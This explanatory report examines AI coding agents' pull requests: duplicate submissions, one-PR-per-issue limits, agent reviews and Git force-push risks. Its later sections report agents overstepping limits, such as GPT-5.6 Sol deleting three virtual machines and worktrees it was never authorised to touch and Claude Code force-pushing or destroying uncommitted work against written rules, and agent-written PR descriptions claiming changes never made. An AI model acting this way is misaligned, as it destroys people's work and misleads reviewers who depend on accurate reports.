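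Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how much this helps. They gave a small open model real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems with tests for the fixes. On 270 of these issues, the model's first attempt was correct 31.9% of the time. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 46.7% of the issues. But when the agent had to choose which attempt to submit, it chose a correct one for only 33.5%.

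Almost all the benefit disappeared because the agent couldn't identify its best fixes. The tests it wrote often accepted incorrect fixes, since a test can repeat the same misunderstanding as the code. The researchers then trained the model, partly by rewarding tests that caught incorrect fixes. After training, its first attempt was correct for 43.0% of the issues, and its choice among eight attempts was correct for 50.5%.

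They also tried running each test on the code with and without the fix, a simple check that needs no training. A test that passes both times gets no credit because it hasn't detected the bug. For the photo program, a useful test must crash on `été.jpg` before the fix and pass afterwards. It should also check the new file name, or it will accept a fix that strips the accents. A search method that combined this check with varied approaches fixed 264 of the 500 issues. Making eight ordinary attempts and choosing one at the end fixed 234 and took about twice as many steps.

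Other experiments show that the benefit of extra attempts depends on who or what chooses among them. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict test results raised the success rate from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. Two earlier judging models reached only about 59.5%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, found gains of just 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points from choosing among three attempts on three related benchmarks. Extra attempts are useful, but without a good way to choose among them, they mostly add to the code someone has to read.

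### Keeping the losing attempts private

Comparing several agents' attempts doesn't require several pull requests. In the code editor Cursor, the `/best-of-n` command gives the same task to several models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the project's files, and the editor doesn't merge any of the results, according to Cursor's *Worktrees*. The user chooses one result and can then open a single pull request from that copy. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option that allows up to four attempts at tasks run on the company's servers, according to OpenAI's *Command line options*.

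Suppose a contributor runs three models on issue 212, tests each fix on files with French and Japanese names, and submits only one. The maintainer gets one pull request, one run of the test suite and one discussion. The person who wanted several attempts does the work of comparing them, which seems fair. If the contributor learned something from a rejected version, such as why the accents must stay, they can mention it in the pull request description.

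This arrangement satisfies a limit of one pull request per issue while keeping most of the benefit of parallel work. It doesn't coordinate separate contributors, though, so five careful people working on the same issue will still send five pull requests.

### Closing outside pull requests

Some projects avoid that problem by taking reports from outsiders and writing the code themselves. Since January, tldraw, a drawing tool for web applications, has automatically closed pull requests from outside contributors. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, doesn't object to AI-written code and expects tldraw's own team to use AI. Ruiz argues that when code is easy to write and bad code looks much like good code, "the value of external contribution is probably less than zero".

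Ruiz had added to the problem himself by using a Claude command to turn hasty notes into issues, which sometimes produced a polished report of a bug that didn't exist. Strangers then gave these reports to their agents and sent fixes, and nobody had asked whether the issues made sense. Ruiz considers asking that question the valuable part of the work, and thinks outsiders should contribute "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care".

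Flue, a framework for building agents that grew out of Astro's triage system, has a slightly gentler policy. According to Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, the project closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Once the maintainers decide what to do, their own agents design and write the change and do the first review. Grammel gives a practical reason to prefer using the maintainers' own agents. A team that has watched one agent fix a certain kind of bug many times knows how far to trust it, but has no such record for a stranger's agent.

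Under this policy, the five fixes for issue 212 would become reports about the same crash, and the photo program's agent could write one pull request. This enforces the limit of one pull request per issue better than any cap on individual contributors. But agents can also write surplus issues, so part of the sorting work moves from pull requests to issues. Hernanz says that coding agents have already increased the number of reports Next.js has to review.

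The policy also removes the usual way for a newcomer to become a maintainer. Fred Schott, who created Astro and Flue, worries about what happens to a project with few maintainers when they go on holiday. Latent Space suggests that people could earn trust through discussion instead. That might identify thoughtful users, but it gives them little practice at maintaining the code.

### Who can afford it

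Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, describes the project as a test of how people would build software "if tokens don't matter", in a post quoted by Reece (2026). Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge. Steinberger's team of about three keeps roughly 100 Codex agents running, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI agents*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that their 30-day bill was $1,305,088.81 and that OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, paid it.

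That sum also covers writing code and hunting for bugs, so reviewing alone must have cost less. OpenClaw also receives an extreme number of pull requests. In *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, Bathija (2026) counted 3,400 a week by February, up from two a week in December. Fewer than 9.3% of the later ones got merged. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells automated review and supplies it to OpenClaw, but the figures still show how many pull requests a popular project may have to sort.

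Next.js's agent took about 30 minutes per issue, or more than 1,100 hours for the whole backlog. At the same rate, a volunteer project with 40 open issues would need 20 hours. Vercel and Astro have both published code that others can reuse. Finding a volunteer with time to set up the agents, correct their mistakes and keep their instructions current may be harder. Astro's system took months of adjustment, and the triage agent kept making the same harmful change until a maintainer added a comment explaining the code.

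AutoGPT's instruction files and template are a cheaper place to start because the contributor's agent does most of the extra work. The photo program could copy both without paying for any agents, although a stranger's agent may ignore them. Vercel's approach gives maintainers more control, but they have to pay for it.

### When an agent's approval looks like a person's

Pull requests may get plenty of reviews without much human attention, so a project that counts reviews can't assume that people wrote them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had reviews only from agents, 8.1% had reviews only from people, and the rest had both. These figures probably understate human involvement, because maintainers can read code without leaving a comment.

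*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agentic pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests. The drop doesn't establish that people were reading more of the code, even though it looks like better oversight.

An automated review can help a person who reads the code, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which experienced developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The automated comments also shifted their attention. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to use an agent's review to decide where a person should look.

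Vercel keeps the final decision with a person, and Next.js still requires human review of code, though its agents may now close the clearest issues. Human review protects a project only if the reviewer does more than confirm the agents' evidence. An agent that reads issue 212 as a request to stop the crash may strip the accents, write a test that passes and get approval from a second agent that read the issue the same way, so the maintainer has to reread the issue to work out what the user wanted.

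## Whether one pull request per issue prevents duplicate work

A limit of one pull request per issue helps only if agents often send several for the same issue and the extra ones come from agents subject to the limit. So far researchers have only observational data, with no comparison between agents that had the rule and agents that didn't. Their studies show roughly how common duplicates are and give some clues about who sends them.

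### What the AIDev dataset records

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests made with AI coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 of them, made with Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Most researchers use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, for which AIDev also includes comments, reviews and linked issues.

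The dataset ends on August 1, 2025, so it reflects the agents in use at that time. Codex wrote 65% of the smaller set and Claude Code only 1.4%, though Claude Code has since become far more common in public repositories. Agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in June 2026 alone, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. That is about 18 times as many as in the whole dataset. Newer samples will leave out projects that have since turned off pull requests, and those projects may have the most duplicates.

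The data also leave out most of what happened before a pull request appeared. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the user's prompt is usually missing. Nobody can tell from AIDev which agents were told to open only one pull request.

The smaller set contains 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most 15% of its pull requests have a recorded issue. For the rest, an agent told to open one pull request per issue may have no issue number to use, although some of the tasks probably came from a company's own tracker or a chat. The links lead to 4,614 different issues, so at most 309 of them connect an agent's pull request to an issue that an earlier one had named.

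### Duplicates among rejected pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines why projects reject agents' pull requests. Developers had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests in the study. The researchers took 600 of the rejected ones, spread across the five agents, and labelled each by hand with its main reason for rejection. They labelled 142 as duplicates because a maintainer had pointed to another pull request with the same change. The only more common reason was a lack of meaningful human review, which accounted for 228.

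Duplicates make up 23.7% of the 600 unmerged pull requests in the sample. The share is 25.3% without the 38 that had disappeared from GitHub or become inaccessible before the researchers could read them. Since 28.5% of all agentic pull requests went unmerged, these duplicates represent about 7% of the total. That estimate is rough because the sample gives each agent similar weight, while Codex wrote most of the pull requests.

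Some of the 142 weren't competing attempts. One project had split its own work across pull requests, then closed one because a newer one "consolidates all GFQL code changes into a single PR". A limit of one pull request per issue might have saved the project from splitting and recombining the work, or it might have given reviewers one very large pull request from the start. Ehsani and colleagues don't count these cases separately.

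Other researchers labelled samples from the same dataset and got quite different results. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found that another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of rejected bug fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, put the share at 5.9%. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, looked at all kinds of changes, not only bug fixes, and found 9.2%.

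| Study | Rejected agentic pull requests | Category | Share | No clear reason, or no real review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | Duplicate | 23.7% | 38.0% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | Resolved by another pull request | 22.1% | 8.6% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | Another solution chosen | 9.2% | 69.0% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes, without Codex | Superseded | 5.9% | 49.3% |

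The gap between the two studies of bug fixes is the most puzzling. Leaving out Codex doesn't explain it, because without Codex the share in Alam and colleagues' sample rises to 27%. The gap more likely reflects how thoroughly each team looked for duplicates. Alam and colleagues followed the linked issues to see whether another merged pull request had closed them. Abujadallah and colleagues worked mainly from the discussion and found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 closures. Many pull requests closed without explanation are probably duplicates, so I lean towards the higher figures.

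In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) attribute 31.2% of 353 rejections to workflow. This figure doesn't narrow the range much, because the category combines duplicates with inactivity, tests and submissions to the wrong place.

The share of rejected fixes that another pull request had overtaken also varied by product. In Alam and colleagues' sample, it was 31.8% for Copilot but only 8.8% for Codex. Robbes and colleagues suggest a possible reason: Codex users tend to revise the work privately before they open a pull request, while Copilot opens one early and revises it in public. Discarded Codex attempts may therefore never appear as rejected pull requests, as Copilot's do.

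People duplicate each other's work too. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejected pull requests that had no sign of an agent, and in 15.6% of them the project had chosen another solution, compared with 9.2% for agents. The human figure comes from only 17 pull requests, so the difference may be chance. Projects also reject agents' work somewhat more often, and allowing for this, the known cases come to about 2% of agents' closed pull requests and 3% of people's. Both figures are minimums because many rejections had no explanation, but they give no reason to think an agent's pull request is especially likely to be a duplicate. Maintainers' trouble may come from the number of pull requests agents send.

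Raskin and colleagues found far fewer duplicates than Ehsani and colleagues did, but they looked only at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, of which 76, or about 4%, were duplicates. A maintainer who receives a second decent fix for a crash will probably close it as a duplicate without calling it slop, so it would not be in that sample. Ehsani and colleagues started with rejected work of any quality, including drafts that a project's own developers had replaced. Raskin and colleagues also counted already fixed issues separately from duplicates.

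### What overlapping pull requests show

Duplicates are easiest to produce when several agents work on one repository at once, which was already common in 2025. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests they studied were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same agent product.

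Ten very busy repositories accounted for 91.4% of those pairs, however, and about 60% of repositories had no overlap. Much of the rest may be one person running several tasks on purpose. A developer who assigns agents to three separate issues at once will have three overlapping pull requests but no duplicates. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study of 25,264 agentic pull requests from May to July 2025, in which a single developer handled the reviewing and fixing for 78.9%.

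Xu and colleagues then tested whether overlapping changes could be combined. They took one pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two branches in Git, which gave a usable result for 716 pairs. Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of the same-product pairs and 41.7% of the cross-product pairs. The cross-product figure is based on 115 pairs, and repositories that use several products may differ from the others in ways that make conflicts more likely.

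A textual conflict means that Git can't combine two changes automatically, usually because both edited the same lines or because one edited a file that the other deleted. Someone has to resolve each conflict, so the conflict rate is a fair measure of extra work, but it is a poor measure of duplication. Two agents that fix unrelated bugs in the same function will conflict. Two fixes for issue 212 might not, if one strips the accents when the photo program reads a file name and the other preserves them when it writes the new one. Git would merge both, and the program would still lose the accents. Exact duplicates don't conflict either, because Git keeps a single copy of a change that both sides made.

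In 15.1% of the conflicts, both branches added a file with the same name but different contents. This is the best hint of repeated work in these results, but it could also happen if two agents each created a `utils.py` for their own helper functions.

### Five obedient agents

If five users of the photo program each send an agent to work on issue 212 on the same day, the maintainer gets five pull requests even when every agent opens only one.

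Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* reports that most individual agent contributions to Transformers are incomplete or wrong, but that they usually cluster around real problems.

Searching for existing pull requests would help a lot. In the table below, each agent needs 20 minutes to write and test its fix. The last two columns show what happens if it searches before starting, and if it searches again just before opening the pull request.

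| User | Agent starts | No search | Search at the start | Search at the start and the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | Opens at 9:20 | Opens at 9:20 | Opens at 9:20 |
| B | 9:10 | Opens at 9:30 | Opens at 9:30 | Stops at 9:30 |
| C | 9:25 | Opens at 9:45 | Stops at 9:25 | Stops at 9:25 |
| D | 11:00 | Opens at 11:20 | Stops at 11:00 | Stops at 11:00 |
| E | 15:00 | Opens at 15:20 | Stops at 15:00 | Stops at 15:00 |
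| Pull requests | | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The first search misses work that another agent hasn't submitted yet. User B's agent finds nothing at 9:10 because A's pull request doesn't exist yet. The second search finds that pull request. By then B's agent has wasted 20 minutes of computing, but that matters much less than wasting a maintainer's time. Duplicates are still possible if two agents search within a few seconds of each other, both find nothing and both open a pull request.

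Agents working on the same problem can finish close together. *Three Bobs, One Bug Fix* (Bob, 2026), a post on an AI agent's blog, describes three sessions of that agent picking up the same issue and writing nearly identical fixes within 29 minutes of the issue being filed. The last session had nothing left to commit. A session that searched for existing work only once, at the start, could easily have missed the other two.

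To remove the race completely, an agent would have to claim the issue before starting, for example by getting the project to assign it. The claim would need to expire, because if user A's agent crashes at 9:05, the other four may otherwise wait for a fix that never comes. With either a claim or a search, the first fix blocks the others even if it is the one that strips the accents. I think an agent that finds an existing pull request should tell its user and let them decide whether they have something better, instead of always stopping.

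A search for "212" also misses any pull request that doesn't mention the number, and a third of the pull requests in the slop study linked no issue. The same bug may also have two issue numbers. *Automation keeps opening duplicate PRs for the same bug*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, describes a scheduled bug-finding agent that files a new ticket and opens a new pull request on every run until somebody merges the first fix. After a few days away, a maintainer could find three to five identical pull requests. Each has its own ticket, so the agent has technically kept to one per issue. Deduplicating the tickets might catch some of these, but the agent needs to compare the bug with the fixes already waiting to be merged.

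The limit looks most useful when one user starts several sessions on the same issue. The later agent then only has to find that user's earlier pull request, and nobody else has to cooperate. Most agentic pull requests involve only one developer, so this case could account for a large part of the duplicates. But the studies don't report how many of the competing pull requests were written by the same person, another person or another agent, which would be the most useful figure here.

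### The risk of larger pull requests

A limit on the number of pull requests doesn't limit how much an agent can put into each one. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Code's pull requests from February to April 2025 with human ones from the same developers and repositories. Among merged pull requests, 39.9% of the 213 agentic ones served several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the 221 human ones.

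Pull requests with more than one purpose are less of a problem than they sound, because the researchers sorted changes by kind, such as bug fix, new feature, documentation or tests. A fix for issue 212 that comes with a test therefore counts as having two purposes, though most reviewers would be annoyed if the test were missing. The most common combinations in the agentic pull requests were tests together with features, reorganised code or bug fixes.

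Tests don't account for the whole difference. Of the 213 agentic pull requests, 85 had several purposes but only 40 changed tests, so at least 45 (21%) had several purposes without changing any tests. That is still well above the human figure. Some of these combinations are also harmless, such as a fix and a correction to the manual.

Reviewers sometimes object to the size of a pull request. One project in Watanabe and colleagues' sample closed a pull request "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs". Nakashima and colleagues found eight agentic pull requests rejected mainly for being too large, seven of them from Claude Code, and no human ones. Eight out of 545 is not many, but reviewers may also merge oversized changes that were slow and frustrating to review, and a count of rejections misses those.

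A limit of one pull request per issue could make this problem worse if the agent reads it as one per session, or if a single issue needs several separate changes. Otherwise it shouldn't, provided the agent may separately report any other bug it notices.

There is no direct evidence on whether a limit encourages bundling. Watanabe and colleagues didn't compare different instructions, so their figures can't settle it. I would still add to the rule that each pull request should deal with only one issue, and let the agent ask its user before splitting a large job. Otherwise an agent can satisfy the limit by submitting one enormous diff.

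### An experiment that would settle it

A company that runs a hosted agent could test the rule fairly easily by randomly assigning each repository one of three instructions for the agent: no limit, one pull request per issue, or one per issue with a search at the start and the end. Assigning whole repositories is better than assigning users, because two users with different instructions may send agents to the same issue. It also lets the company include duplicates that have different issue numbers.

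People who don't know which group a repository belongs to should decide which pull requests address the same problem. Relying on maintainers' comments would miss duplicates that were closed without comment. The researchers would also need to record who started each agent, how long reviewers spent on each problem, how many unrelated changes each pull request contained and whether the bug was fixed. Halving the number of pull requests doesn't help if the remaining ones take twice as long to read, or if the only fix submitted for an issue is a bad one.

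The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If 7% of pull requests are duplicates without the rule, detecting a fall to 3.5% would take about 630 pull requests per group under the usual statistical standards, or perhaps several thousand after accounting for similarities between pull requests in the same repository. Agents now open that many in minutes. The company could test only its own agent this way, so the result would be little evidence of how the rule affects strangers using different companies' agents, unless those companies agreed to run the experiment together.

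## Whether updating existing work protects it

Having an agent update an existing pull request avoids duplicates and can also preserve other people's code, the discussion of it and the purpose that reviewers agreed to. How much is preserved depends on how the agent makes the update, because some Git commands add to a branch and others replace what is there.

### Adding commits and rewriting history

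Pull request 213 starts from commit A, the main version. The agent's first fix, commit B, strips the accents. A reviewer then pushes commit R, a test with an accented name, but the agent's own copy of the branch still ends at B.

```text
Branch on GitHub before the update:   A---B---R
Agent fetches R and adds a commit:    A---B---R---C
Agent amends B and force-pushes:      A---B'
```

If the agent fetches the test and adds commit C, which keeps the accents, everyone's work stays on the branch.

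Git can't edit a commit, so an agent that amends B makes a corrected copy, B′, with a new identifier. A rebase does the same to a series of commits, usually to place them on top of newer work. Neither affects anyone else while the result stays on the agent's machine. An ordinary push of B′ would fail, but a force-push would succeed and remove the reviewer's test from the branch.

Git has a safer variant, `--force-with-lease`, which blocks the push if the branch has gained commits since the agent last fetched it. But if the agent fetches R and then force-pushes without including it, the check normally passes and the test still disappears.

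A commit dropped by a force-push is usually recoverable, and restoring it may take only ten minutes if someone notices the loss. The reviewer still has R and can push it again, and Git keeps a local log of where each branch used to point. GitLab's *Git rebase and force push* recommends making a backup branch first, which takes one command. Uncommitted edits are much more vulnerable. Running `git reset --hard` can erase an afternoon's work, because it returns files to their state at a chosen commit and Git normally has no copy of the edits it discards.

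### What happens to the review

*Rebasing A Pull Request on GitHub* (2013) warned that force-pushing would lose comments on particular lines, but not comments on the pull request as a whole. GitHub now keeps the line comments and labels them outdated when the code under them changes. In *Force push and rebase*, a discussion among developers of the LLVM compiler tools, one participant says that adding a commit also makes comments outdated, and that comments survive a plain rebase well.

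The better objection today is that a force-push can hide what changed. A reviewer can read a new commit on its own, but after a force-push that mixes the agent's correction with a week of other people's changes, the reviewer may have to reread everything. The LLVM guidance in *Update documentation for the new GitHub workflow* (Hähnle, 2023) is to avoid rebasing and force-pushing during review. For branches that need a rebase, the participant in the forum discussion suggests the compromise of force-pushing the rebase alone, then adding the real change as a separate commit, so that reviewers can see which part they haven't read. An agent could easily do this, as long as it first checks that nobody else has pushed to the branch.

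Adding commits can also weaken a review. If an agent pushes new commits after a maintainer approves a pull request, the approval may still count even though nobody has read the new code. GitHub has a setting that dismisses approvals when new commits arrive, but projects have to turn it on.

The agent may also interrupt someone who is still working on the branch. If the reviewer is writing a second test when commit C arrives, Git will reject their next push until they combine the two versions. That usually takes a minute, or longer if the agent and the reviewer edited the same lines. After a force-push, the reviewer's copy still contains the old commit B, and a careless merge could bring the accent-stripping code back.

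### Rules against undoing other people's changes

OpenHands' clause about existing pull requests doesn't protect the work in them, since a force-push to pull request 213 also counts as updating it. Other companies' prompts address this problem more directly.

The Codex prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* forbids the agent to revert changes it did not make unless explicitly asked. The agent also may not amend a commit unless asked, or use `git reset --hard` without a request or approval. OpenAI added the rule on amending in November 2025 through a one-line edit, *feat: clarify that gpt-5-codex should not amend commits unless requested* (Sottiaux, 2025). The copy of a Codex release that Tech Dev Notes held in August still contained the rule against reverting.

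Zed backs up its similar instruction with a technical barrier. When the editor's sandbox is on, the agent's commands can't write to the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's history, until the user approves. A model that fails to follow the instruction can't rewrite a commit without permission, although it can overwrite an ordinary file.

Anthropic's rules for Claude Code focus on Git commands. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), the agent must never force-push to the main branch. It may amend a commit only if the user asks or an automatic check has edited the files, and it must first check who wrote the commit. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) reproduces the instructions from March, which list `push --force` and `reset --hard` among the destructive commands the agent must avoid. Users can remove this whole block of instructions with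 one setting.

An agent can't always tell its own commits from a developer's by checking the author. An agent on a developer's computer often commits under the developer's name, so Git may show the same author for both. The agent would then have to remember what it wrote, which it can't do in a new session.

Under the Codex prompt, the agent should ignore unrelated changes that were already in the folder, but stop immediately and ask if unexpected changes appear during the work. If someone edits the manual while Codex fixes the crash, either instruction could apply. Stopping is safer, though a user who has to answer the same question every few minutes may turn the rule off.

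The user can also override nearly all these rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple request like "reset the branch" may turn out to mean a hard reset or a force-push. The user may not know that the reviewer's test is on the branch, so an agent should say which contributors' commits would be lost before it treats the request as permission.

OpenAI has tried training as well as instructions. It found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting changes. The model earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of later models in which the testers deliberately planted user changes in the way of the task:

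| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions and trained the GPT-5.6 family to manage without them. Sol came close to GPT-5.5's score, but 0.83 is still low for an agent that can delete a person's work. The test was meant to be hard, so ordinary use should produce far fewer failures. The second column also matters, because an agent can score well on avoidance while failing to do the job.

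### Work that agents have destroyed

In the best-documented case, from inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository, often used to keep one task's edits separate. The agent later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost, and stopped when the user objected. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone recovered the work.

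After the model's release in July, users reported that it had deleted files and production databases. One of them had given the agent full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes the reports as an incident with real harm, but its only evidence is press coverage. These cases go well beyond pull requests, but they involve the same mistake of treating permission to do a task as permission to remove whatever is in the way.

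Claude Code's users have reported losses too. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) describes three unconnected reports, filed between April 25 and May 8, of the agent destroying uncommitted work with Git commands. *Prevent Claude Code Force-Push to Main* cites a report of an unattended session that force-pushed to a team's main branch at 3 a.m. and was discovered the next morning. That page is a weak source because it promotes a tool for blocking such commands. In *How I stopped Claude Code from force-pushing to main*, Belsky describes a near miss on a repository with five other contributors. The agent tried to force-push despite a written rule against it, and Belsky cancelled the command at the confirmation prompt.

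None of these accounts gives a rate, and a handful of losses among many millions of agent sessions could be a tiny risk per session. Newer models may also be safer. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, though it tested this in browsing and workplace settings.

The accounts are more useful for showing which work is at risk. Several involve uncommitted edits, which a rule about pull requests can't protect because they aren't in a pull request yet. Telling an agent to update existing work may increase the danger if the agent then works in a folder where a person is halfway through an edit. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests that the agent create a separate worktree or copy of the project when it needs one, and stop before doing anything destructive or irreversible. A separate copy keeps the two sets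 of edits apart, but the virtual machine case shows it doesn't protect them from an agent that is cleaning up. Committing work early and pushing it to a private branch is a better safeguard, and it doesn't depend on the agent.

### Keeping the title or rewriting it

An update can leave all the code intact and still mislead readers, so it matters that OpenHands' prompt preserves pull request titles while OpenAI's `codex-pr-body` skill rewrites them.

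Both rules work for pull request 213, whose title stays accurate when the agent decides to keep the accents. They give different results if the agent also adds an option for renaming files in bulk. Under OpenHands' rule, the title would omit the new feature. Under OpenAI's, the title would mention it, but a reviewer who had agreed to look at a crash fix would also have to review a feature. The bulk renaming belongs in another pull request. A sensible way to combine the rules is to keep a pull request's purpose fixed and update its wording to match the code.

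Rewriting a description can also remove something that people rely on, such as a tester's checklist or a warning about old files. OpenAI's skill has the agent look for key information to preserve and never delete an image, because the author may have no other copy. GitHub keeps earlier versions of an edited description, so readers who notice the change can usually recover the text. Adding new text below the old, the default in GitHub Agentic Workflows, avoids the loss but can leave the description contradicting itself, with "strips the accents" a few lines above "keeps the accents".

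The skill limits the description to the net change and leaves out attempts that the author later undid. This shortens the description, but a failed attempt is sometimes the most useful part. A future contributor who doesn't know that users rejected `ete.jpg` may propose it again. The skill already requires the agent to explain the reason for a change before describing it, so the agent could keep one sentence on why the accents must stay. Another company's skill, *PR description and title from branch changes*, fills in the project's template from the branch's code, which rarely contains that kind of reason.

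An outdated description can outlast the pull request. Many projects squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it. In LLVM, the description becomes the default message for that commit, according to Hähnle's thread. If nobody corrects it, the project's permanent history will record that the fix strips accents when it does the opposite.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They scored each one on whether the length of its description suited the amount of code, whether the file types the description mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the kind of task. They set the cut-off score using 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had checked by hand.

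The method flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly inconsistent. The true figure could be higher, because the method caught only 55% of the misaligned cases in a hand-checked sample, although about a quarter of the cases it flagged in that sample were false alarms. It would also miss subtle errors, such as a description that gives the wrong reason for a correct fix.

The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent pull requests by type of inconsistency. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. The omissions most closely match the case where a pull request gains changes after its description is written. But the study compared only one description with one set of changes for each pull request, so it can't show whether the two agreed at the start.

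Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for much of that gap, which weakens it as evidence that reviewers reject pull requests for bad descriptions. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects merged only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some were unfinished attempts. A project would reject an empty pull request however well the agent described it. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% and 82%, which is still a large difference, and the researchers found an association after allowing for the agent, the size of the change and the type of task.

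Flagged pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. Most of the extra 40 hours was probably spent waiting, though the researchers describe it as waste, and the flagged pull requests received fewer comments and reviews.

People write poor descriptions too. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 agentic pull requests with 6,618 human ones. Agents' messages for individual commits matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). This pattern suggests that an agent that has added several commits could benefit from rereading the full diff before it edits the description.

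### When to open a new pull request

Updating a pull request sometimes preserves very little of it. If the maintainers decide that the photo program should stop renaming files altogether, the agent would have to replace nearly every line of pull request 213, and most of the comments would refer to code that no longer exists. A new pull request would be easier to read, but the discussion would remain on the old one. In *How to avoid git push --force to a pull request(PR)?*, a contributor to OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, rejects starting over for that reason. Reviewers can normally still read the old page, but they have to know that it exists.

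An agent also has good reason to start a new branch when the existing one is abandoned. If the author of a half-finished fix hasn't replied for three months, for example, someone else's agent can copy the commits and continue from there. Copying the commits, rather than rewriting the code, keeps the original author's name on the work. The agent's user should ask the author first and allow a reasonable time for an answer.

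The agent may also lack permission to push to the contributor's branch, which is usually in the contributor's own fork. GitHub lets contributors give the project's maintainers access, but that access doesn't extend to a stranger's agent. The agent can instead suggest the change in a review comment or open a pull request against the contributor's branch. A competing pull request makes sense only if the contributor declines or doesn't respond.

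In each case, the new description should link to the old pull request, for example with "Replaces #213", and explain why an update wouldn't do. It should also include any decisions that still apply, such as keeping the accents, and any unanswered objections. GitHub automatically shows the link on the old page. Once the new pull request is open, anyone with permission to close the old one can do so with a comment linking to its replacement.

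The user or a maintainer should decide whether to replace a pull request. Otherwise, an agent could leave a reviewer's objection unanswered by closing the pull request and opening a new one where the objection doesn't appear.

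## Whether API access is safer and more reliable than browsing

OpenHands' system prompt includes a rule, under the heading "SECURITY", that the agent should prefer the code host's API to a browser. Using the API might reduce the number of mistakes an agent makes or the harm they do. Browser agents have improved so much since 2024 that the first benefit has mostly disappeared in recent tests. The harm a mistake can do depends more on what the agent's token or login allows than on whether the agent uses the API or a browser.

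### Pull request 213 by API and by browser

Suppose the agent has pushed its fix for the photo program to a branch called `fix-212`. Through GitHub's API, the request for a pull request could look like this:

```json
{
  "title": "Fix crash on accented file names",
  "head": "fix-212",
  "base": "main",
  "body": "Fixes #212",
  "draft": true
}
```

The `head` field specifies the branch with the fix, and `base` specifies the branch to merge it into. If `fix-212` already has an open pull request into `main`, GitHub returns an error instead of creating another.

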